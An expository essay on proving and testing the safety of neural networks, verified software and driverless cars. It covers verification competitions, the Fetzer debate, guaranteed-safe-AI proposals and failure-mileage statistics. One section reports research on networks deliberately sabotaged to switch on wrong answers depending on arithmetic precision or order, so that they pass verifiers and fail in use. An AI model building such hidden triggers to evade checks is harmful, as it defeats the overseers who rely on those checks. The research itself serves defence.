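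Specification is much easier for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its neural networks take five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. They produce a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. An engineer can therefore state properties that bear directly on safety. For example, if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. Such a property only needs a range for each input measurement and a comparison of the output scores. Khlaaf and Ryan consider Reluplex, an early constraint-solving verifier, promising for systems like this, where engineers could have specified a conventional program for the same job.

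The competition uses ten properties and 45 ACAS Xu networks, which yield 186 problems. When researchers first posed them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which a network's scores break a stated rule. An aviation specialist can judge whether that encounter matters, which is rarely as easy to do with a changed pixel pattern.

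As with the robot searching a grid for a person, these proofs still depend on accurate sensors.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that came first overall in the 2026 competition. The inputs are the individual numbers the network receives, so a colour image has three per pixel.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
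|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's calculation fixed. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and every pixel may vary. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this problem set, had also removed the images that a simple method could verify, so 61.5% understates what the tool can do with such networks in general.

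Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200 transformer properties. The competition can penalise a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of this problem set had already discarded images with known counterexamples. ACT's score has therefore not been refuted, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

Object detection is closer to what a car needs, because the network has to locate things as well as name them. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties for a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used detector. The images measured 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a two-megapixel camera frame has about 740 times as many pixels. A property held if at least one box still identified the same object.

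Networks for driving can be far larger. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that a perception network may have billions of parameters, and conclude that this rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art networks. A network with one billion parameters is about 13,000 times the size of the larger transformer in the table. Many robot models of 2025 and 2026 are transformers that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so they are very large and also use the operations that verifiers handle worst.

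The verifiers can also give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition received at least one penalty for an incorrect answer or an invalid counterexample. The winner's single penalty came on a problem set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, a tool built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second without a penalty, which is encouraging but shows only that the organisers caught no error. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program could check.

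### Closing the loop from camera to vehicle

Safety depends on what the vehicle does over time, so a proof has to cover the loop in which the network's output moves the vehicle and the movement changes the next input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the case where a network acts as the controller and differential equations describe the vehicle. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition on verifying such mixed systems, has a category for this case. A verifier can start from a set of vehicle states, bound the network's commands, calculate every state the vehicle could reach next, and repeat. The controllers in these problems can be very small. One set of 12 problems in the 2026 VNN-COMP covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three tools decided all 12.

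No equation describes well how a vehicle's position determines the image from its camera. Mitra and colleagues survey several ways to replace that relationship with something simpler. Their running example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, and the property to be proved is that it never strays more than a fixed distance from the centre line.

One approach trains a second network to generate the images. VNN-COMP includes a taxiing controller joined to such a generator. The combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent all variation in the surroundings. Verifiers can handle so few inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59. The properties require the controller's output to stay close to a simple linear formula, which can then replace the controller in a larger proof. But they cover only images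 the generator can produce. If the generator's training images never included a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof may not cover that case.

Perception contracts avoid images altogether. A contract states how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, and engineers then prove the rest of the system safe for every estimate that the contract allows. As an illustration, let s be the aircraft's true distance from the centre line in metres, positive to the right, and let it stay safe while |s| ≤ 5. The network estimates s + e, where e is its error. At each step, the controller steers back by half the estimated distance, while wind pushes the aircraft sideways by an amount w of up to 1 metre. The next position is

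s − (s + e)/2 + w = s/2 − e/2 + w

The aircraft is guaranteed to stay within 5 metres if |s| + |e| ≤ 8. The estimate can therefore be wrong by up to 8 metres when the aircraft is on the centre line, but by only 3 metres at the edge of the safe zone. A single error limit for all positions would have to be 3 metres, so contracts that vary with the situation are useful.

This proof is easy, but someone still has to show that the network obeys the contract. Mitra and colleagues explain that a neural network verifier cannot do this because the contract relates the estimate to the true position, which isn't one of the network's inputs. Engineers instead compare estimates with known positions in simulations or instrumented trials. The evidence for the contract therefore comes from a sample, even when everything derived from the contract is proved. Researchers have also used contracts to find safe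 operating conditions. They start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until the contract fits the data and the safety proof succeeds. For automated landing, this produced ranges of daylight and sun angle.

A probabilistic version replaces the camera and network with measured error rates. If the network outputs "left" for 95% of test images taken left of the centre line, "centre" for 4% and "right" for 1%, the model uses those figures as probabilities. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. The test images have to represent real operating conditions, and some researchers add confidence intervals because the rates are estimates.

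The model has a further weakness if it treats errors in different frames as independent. Ten mistaken "right" reports in a row would then have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but a smear on the lens can cause the same error in every frame. The calculated chance of leaving the taxiway would therefore be far too low, even if each individual error rate were accurate.

Farrell and colleagues describe a working underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables using sonar. Its engineers verified both the neural networks that divide the sonar image into regions and some aspects of the closed loop. They supplemented the proofs with simulation and with calculations during the mission of where the vehicle could go next.

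### When a verified network runs

Most verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0 instead of 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, the answer is 1. The order matters too, because subtracting before adding 1 gives 1 in either format. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may use a different order from one run to the next.

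In 2021, Jia and Rinard used floating-point error to attack verified networks. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only when the verifier and the running network use different numerical precision. The same year, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the solver that some verifiers use. Szász and colleagues went further and built networks whose behavior depends on the machine they run on.

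They began with a network that reads handwritten digits, which its original developers had trained to resist small pixel changes. They inserted a neuron that performs a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic, and a hidden part of the network uses it to switch wrong answers on or off. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse.

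Three more versions behaved differently depending on the order in which the computer added numbers. The researchers ran them in eight settings, combining two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). With one library on a graphics processor, the first of these networks scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed the same images in batches of ten.

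The researchers then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks. Since every network had a hidden fault, a verifier that covered all possible runs should have certified none of the 100 test images.

| What triggers the fault | Where the fault appeared | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | In the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
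| Order of addition, easy for verifiers | 5 of 8 settings | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 settings | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | None of 8 settings | 10 of 10 |

The precision networks and the "harder" network are the clearest evidence, because they passed verification and then failed in actual runs. The hardest network exposed a gap in the verifiers' reasoning, but its fault did not appear in any of the settings tested. All of these networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often an honestly trained network would misbehave. The results matter most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. In an honestly trained network, rounding is most likely to change the answer when two labels have almost equal scores. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which reordering the arithmetic was enough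 to create misleading inputs.

VNN-COMP has had the same difficulty checking counterexamples. In 2026, the organisers ran every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that other software might give different results in such borderline cases.

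Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst possible order of addition is computationally intractable, and they recommend restricting the machine rather than offering a verifier that solves the problem. If the deployed network always adds in the same order, interval propagation that uses that order and the same precision and rounding gives limits that hold for the real output. The verifier must then be given every detail of the deployment, and a new library, processor or batch size may require a new proof. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point. This lets engineers bound the rounding error in advance and include it in the proof.

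## Whether proof alone could be enough

All the proofs about cars and neural networks relied on something physical behaving as expected, such as brakes, sensors or the order in which a processor adds numbers. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the same is true of any proof about a program running on a real machine. His article "Program Verification: The Very Idea", published in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, started a bitter dispute.

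### Fetzer's argument and the replies

Fetzer distinguished a program as a text from a program as something that makes a machine act. Suppose a car's software contains an instruction to brake when an obstacle is less than 25 metres away. The rules of the programming language define what the instruction means, and from those rules one can prove that the program issues the brake command at 20 metres. The rules are true by definition, like the rules of chess, so a proof about the text can be certain. But people can learn only by observation whether the physical chip in this car follows the rules, and a later observation may contradict what they have learned, so a prediction about the car cannot be certain.

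John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Fetzer's title for his reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989). He began by noting that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had each shown how to prove a small program correct, Turing as early as 1948. Their method was an ancestor of the loop invariants used in the car proofs.

Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list message headed *Fetzer*, recalled the article as claiming that program verification is impossible and that the US government should therefore stop funding it. He thought he could refute the first claim in a few lines. If every program satisfies a specification, whatever the program does, then one step of logic proves that a real program on real hardware satisfies it. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible. But such a specification also permits every crash, so the example doesn't show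 that a useful proof can cover the machine's behaviour.

Fetzer denied having made the claim in that form. In a later newsgroup message, he wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and he cited pages of the 1988 article in support. On that reading, the replies do not refute his argument. Any conclusion about a physical machine needs at least one premise based on observation, which is also why a proof about the crossing depends on the state of the road.

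The claim about funding has to be judged separately, because proof might be the best available way to remove certain faults even if it cannot guarantee that a machine is safe. Settling that requires looking at what goes wrong with software that comes with a proof, rather than analysing the word "verification".

### Bugs in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they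 tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. The first silent error the researchers found there involved the test −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right side can only be 0 or 1, so the test is always true, but CompCert's output treated it as false, as it would be if −1 were read as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, the part that reads the source code. Two more came from the formal description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions containing −44,432 where the smallest possible value was −32,768. The next program in the chain rejected these instructions, so the errors never reached running software.

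After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster. The other compilers all had bugs there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover all of C. It is still strong evidence that the proof removed a kind of fault that other teams had failed to remove by testing. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to part of the front end. Regehr, who worked on Csmith, later noted on his blog that more confidence in CompCert would require checking the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, or further testing.

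*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. These protocols are hard to get right because messages can arrive late or twice and servers can crash at any moment. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

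Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar was proved correct only for a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers communicated by a method that can do both. In another of the 11, a Verdi server ran out of memory and crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. This bug is harder to blame on unproved code, because the function that crashed came from the proved part, but the proof did not cover memory use.

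Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines so that repeated requests would run again, and the altered program still passed verification. In a payment system, this omission could make a customer pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. The other bug was in a Chapar example, where a check could never fail because it tested a condition the program had just established.

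The last three faults were in the verification tools. IronFleet's package included a prover that could not start because its bundled libraries were incompatible. A script read the line reporting no errors but stopped before the line reporting that the prover had failed, so it passed every program, including one with a false assertion. In another case, interrupting the verifier produced a message that the files were correct. The mistakes in neural network verifiers show that such faults aren't confined to one project, but none of these three was in the part of the tool that reasons about proofs.

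| Where the fault was | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Code around the proved part | 6 | 11 |
| Specification or formal description | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | None reported | 3 |
| The proved algorithms themselves | 0 | 0 |

The CompCert column leaves out a handful of crashes that Yang and colleagues did not assign to a part of the compiler.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They then sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the systems without proofs are much larger, offer more features and have many users to report problems. But they give a sensible explanation for finding no protocol bugs in the proved systems, which is that a programmer's mistake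 in a proved component survives only if the specification or the tool contains a second mistake that happens to hide it.

### Whether proof is worth its cost

In the same sample, 12 of the 555 bugs (about 2%) were protocol bugs, while 70% were in storage and management tools. One protocol bug may do more damage than many bugs in a management tool, but a team with a limited budget would still have reason to start with something other than a protocol proof.

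Jones (2017), in a mailing-list discussion of the study, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither bug study shows this. Code size gives a rough idea of the effort. Verdi, including its proofs, has 54,000 lines, while LogCabin, an unverified system that implements the same protocol, Raft, has 27,000, although the languages differ and only LogCabin is in real use. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, reported considerable disagreement about whether such proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

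A less laborious option is to prove the design and write the code by hand. Raft has a formal specification, and programmers have implemented it many times. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) describes bugs in several of these programs and attributes them to the step from specification to code. Antithesis also says that there would be many orders of magnitude more bugs without a formal specification. That figure can only be a guess, but Antithesis sells testing, so it has more reason to play down formal methods than to overstate their value.

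The bug studies make a good case for paying for a proof when millions of machines will use a compiler or collision-avoidance rule. They don't justify giving up testing, and advocates of proof rarely suggest doing so. Luckcuck recommends formal methods for autonomous systems as one tool among several.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes building machines from parts that each come with a proof, starting with sensors, memory and processors. Proofs about hardware would rest on the laws of physics, and each part would reveal failure or tampering. Where possible, ordinary code would replace neural networks. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example, a small network that had learned to add. An automatic method turned the network into a Python program, and his group then proved that the program adds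 any two numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper that Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, set out a general scheme with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
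- The verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, for this system in this world model.

For a driverless car, the world model would contain other road users, the weather and the car's own components. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, so that sparing a pedestrian could outrank staying in lane. The car would also check whether the assumptions in its world model still held, and if they did not, it would switch to a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions.

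The main argument for the scheme is that testing cannot give enough confidence when the stakes are very high or when someone is trying to make the system fail. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

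Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This makes the guarantee strong, because a system whose model leaves out a relevant effect doesn't qualify. But the verifier cannot check whether the model has left out any relevant effects.

### The dispute over the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this gap his central objection. He points out that structural engineers' models give them only estimates of strength. Driverless cars have attracted large investments and a great deal of formal work, yet none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only the program, not the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software.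 Roughly half of all missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. The remaining failures illustrate his point about guarantees, but the reduction is still a large benefit, and Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying code.

His other objections concern what a faithful model would need. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect model would need initial measurements, and scientists took years to map a millionth of a human brain. A buyer would also need to know that her machine is the one the proof describes. In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years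 of progress, though he too favoured verified software. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, but proofs may still be possible for systems whose designers keep the cases easy.

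In the comments under Dickson's post, Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points, but replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could supply a design with its proof, and a small trusted program could check the proof with little computation. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Another commenter answered that engineers cannot derive even the details of how water freezes from those laws, and fill the gaps with measurements. If so, a proof about a physical system still needs the kind of physical premise that Fetzer insisted on, at a level above the basic laws. Faster provers would reduce the work of verification, but engineers would still have to measure physical parts such as tyres.

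Another defence is to narrow the claim. One critic of Dickson's post complained that he had attacked the most ambitious version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, a program can compare each order with the list without simulating a body. But a dangerous sequence missing from the list will pass. The equivalent for a car is to prove that it follows a rule, such as keeping a safe following distance, and rely on other evidence for the rest of its driving.

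Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a cautious model of people, which covers a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. At the crossing, it might include the possibility that anyone on the pavement steps out at any moment. If someone could step out 5 metres ahead, the car from the first example, with its half-second delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared, could go no faster than 20 km/h. That speed is tolerable outside a school, but few people would buy a car that drove that slowly along every busy street.

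They give two further answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to plan reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The second answer is better: every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. That is a good reply to someone who trusts tests alone, though it also means the guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true.

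Finally, they would include the model's unreliability in the result. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a system proven safe in the model should stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a car makes two decisions per second, or 7,200 in an hour, and the chance that its model is wrong is at most 1 in 10,000 at each step. The formula then guarantees only a 49% chance of an hour without a violation. This is a lower limit, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but raising it to 99.9% would require a model that is wrong only about once in seven million steps. Verification cannot determine this error rate, so someone has to estimate it from how the car and its surroundings actually behave, and measuring such rare errors takes a great many observations.

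## How many failure-free miles or trials would be needed

A car that has driven a million miles without a crash may be very safe or just lucky. If it crashes on average once every two million miles, it still has a 61% chance of completing a million without a crash. Statisticians can calculate how long a clean record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The record needed to show that deaths are rare is longer than any developer can drive before release.

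### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. Engineers want to rule out a failure rate of p or more, and they accept a probability of at most α that a car this bad passes by luck. They therefore need

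e^(−pn) ≤ α, or n ≥ −ln(α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the system must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at the failure rate the test is meant to rule out.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The required distance is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. At the official 2023 rate of 1.26, the requirement falls to about 238 million miles.

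The same calculation applies to hours of operation. Designers of critical aircraft systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running at once. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued from calculations like this one that testing cannot establish such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures.

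The zero-failure bound requires the fewest miles, because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the car is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to support stronger claims, all at 95% confidence. The human rates in the table are per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
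| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements take even more miles to detect. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, confirming the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

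Identifying a bad system takes far fewer miles than showing that a good one is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. At one crash every 332 miles, a few thousand miles of representative driving are enough to reject the system.

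### What the bound assumes

The calculation holds only if the software stays the same, the trials are independent, and test conditions match those in service.

Miles driven in the same circumstances are not independent trials. A car that repeats a quiet ten-mile loop a hundred times in similar conditions has driven a thousand miles, but most of the later laps add little to what the first one showed. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) warn in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that each extra mile quickly loses value when developers collect most of their miles on familiar roads with little traffic.

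A mismatch between test and service conditions can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose a car is dangerous only on wet roads at night, which make up 10% of its driving in service but only 1% of its test miles. A clean record of 275 million test miles then includes only 2.75 million in the dangerous conditions. This puts an upper limit of 109 deaths per 100 million miles on the rate in those conditions. Since they make up a tenth of driving in service, the overall limit is 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the rate the engineers thought they had ruled out.

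Developers also change the software constantly. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car-parts supplier Bosch calculates for Germany that a car must drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to show an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. Every change to the driving function or its surroundings, he notes, restarts the count. In *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (2019), Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir say the count also restarts after a repair, because a change that fixes one fault may introduce another. By their estimate, each build of the hardware and software would need billions of miles of varied driving.

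Engineers shouldn't have to restart the count of failure-free miles from zero when an update only corrects a street name on the passenger's screen. But if they keep all the old evidence after every update, they ignore the chance that an update introduced a fault. Suppose they are 95% sure that a version meets its safety target, and each update has an independent 2% chance of introducing a fault that makes it miss the target. After ten updates, they can be only about 78% sure, even if nobody has observed a failure. The 2% is a judgement about how well the team controls its changes. Zhao and Yurtsever's survey leaves open whether every minor update needs a new round of tests.

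### Rare, unfamiliar events

Repairs can also make little difference. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that traffic has a "heavy tail", meaning a very large number of unusual situations that are each very rare but together occur often enough to matter.

Two imaginary cities show why this is a problem. In both, a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every million miles. One city has ten kinds of these situations, each occurring once every 10 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In each city, a developer drives 100 million miles, meets about 100 of these situations and fixes the cause of every one.

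In the city with ten kinds, the developer has seen each kind about ten times, and the repairs remove almost all the danger. In the city with 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise was of a different kind, so the repairs remove only about 100 of them, and the car still meets a situation it cannot handle almost exactly once every million miles. The test reports from the two cities would show similar numbers of failures and repairs, so the best way to tell them apart would be to check how often the same kind of surprise recurred.

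Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list the situations in advance, except in the simplest settings. They add that the list would never be finished, because the world keeps changing. A car that drives in a city with a heavy tail of rare situations therefore needs some general ability to cope with novelty, such as slowing down when it cannot interpret the scene. This ability is hard to test with a list of known situations.

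### Starting from earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound does not account for proofs or careful engineering done before the test. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test. But the choice of prior can determine the result, and few engineers could honestly specify a full probability curve for failure rates near one in a hundred million.

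Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to driverless cars, requires engineers to state only a few beliefs that they can defend. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. In a simple version, the engineers state one belief, that with probability θ the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε. They want to reach confidence c that the rate is no higher than a less demanding bound p.

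The least favourable prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that the belief allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad car is most likely to pass unnoticed. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the car is good are at least

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Setting these odds equal to c / (1 − c) and solving for n gives the distance required. For example, p could be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε a tenth of that, and c 95%.

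| Prior probability that the car is ten times safer than people | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

A strong prior cuts the requirement to about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but a weak one raises it. The saving is justified only if proofs, component tests and the record of earlier versions support the 90% prior, and the proofs depend on assumptions about tyres, sensors and other drivers. The method's main advantage is that it shows how much the result depends on the prior, so a regulator who trusts the engineers less can enter a lower number.

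### Finding rare failures in simulation

A simulator can run far more trials than a fleet of cars, but rare events remain rare if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Importance sampling makes these events more frequent and then corrects the result for the increase.

Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 times a car passes a certain crossing. The car hits the person in 1% of these cases and never hits anyone otherwise, so the true rate is one collision per million passes. An ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 collisions, which is roughly the number needed to estimate the rate to within 20%.

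Now let the engineer change the simulator so that someone steps out in half of all runs. Each run receives a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. For a run in which someone steps out, the weight is 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, someone steps out about 10,000 times and the car hits about 100 people. The estimated collision rate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

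This is the right answer, and it took 5,000 times fewer runs. But the weight is calculated from how often people really step out, which the simulation cannot measure. If people really step out once in every 2,000 passes, because a school has opened nearby, the true rate is five times the estimate. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure without revealing the mistake.

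The example also assumes that the car never hits anyone on an ordinary pass. The altered simulator made about 10,000 ordinary runs. If none ended in a collision, the zero-failure bound shows only that the collision rate on such passes is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the estimate of one per million. Each of these runs has a weight of about 2, so a single collision among them would raise the estimate to about 101 per million. The engineer therefore needs some other reason to believe that ordinary passes are safe, and a proof like those about following distance would be a good one.

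Choosing which events to make more frequent requires some idea of where the failures are. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for them. An algorithm controls conditions such as the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses, so over many runs it learns to produce the most probable collisions it can find.

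Suppose a search algorithm can cause a simulated collision either with a pedestrian who sprints into the road at a speed that occurs once in a billion crossings, or with three sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The three errors together have a probability of one in a million if they are independent, so the algorithm ranks them as more likely. The engineer learns about a plausible weakness but not how often the car will crash, because the search looks for particular failures and does not add up the probabilities of all of them. The ranking also depends on the assumed probabilities, and one in a million is too low if the errors share a cause, such as a smeared lens. A failure found in simulation also might not happen on the road.

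Burton mentions that counting near misses as well as collisions gives more information from real driving. Researchers can then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how often a near miss would become a collision. Near misses are more frequent, so the estimate needs fewer miles, but it also needs evidence that near misses and collisions have the same causes.

### Injury crashes in a large driverless fleet

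When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the fleet added about 100 million miles in six months. The hundred-car fleet in the RAND calculation would have needed more than four years to drive that far.

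Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes. The 95% intervals treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
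| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction was only 48% in front-to-rear injury crashes (88, compared with 169 expected), where a careful driver can do less about being hit from behind.

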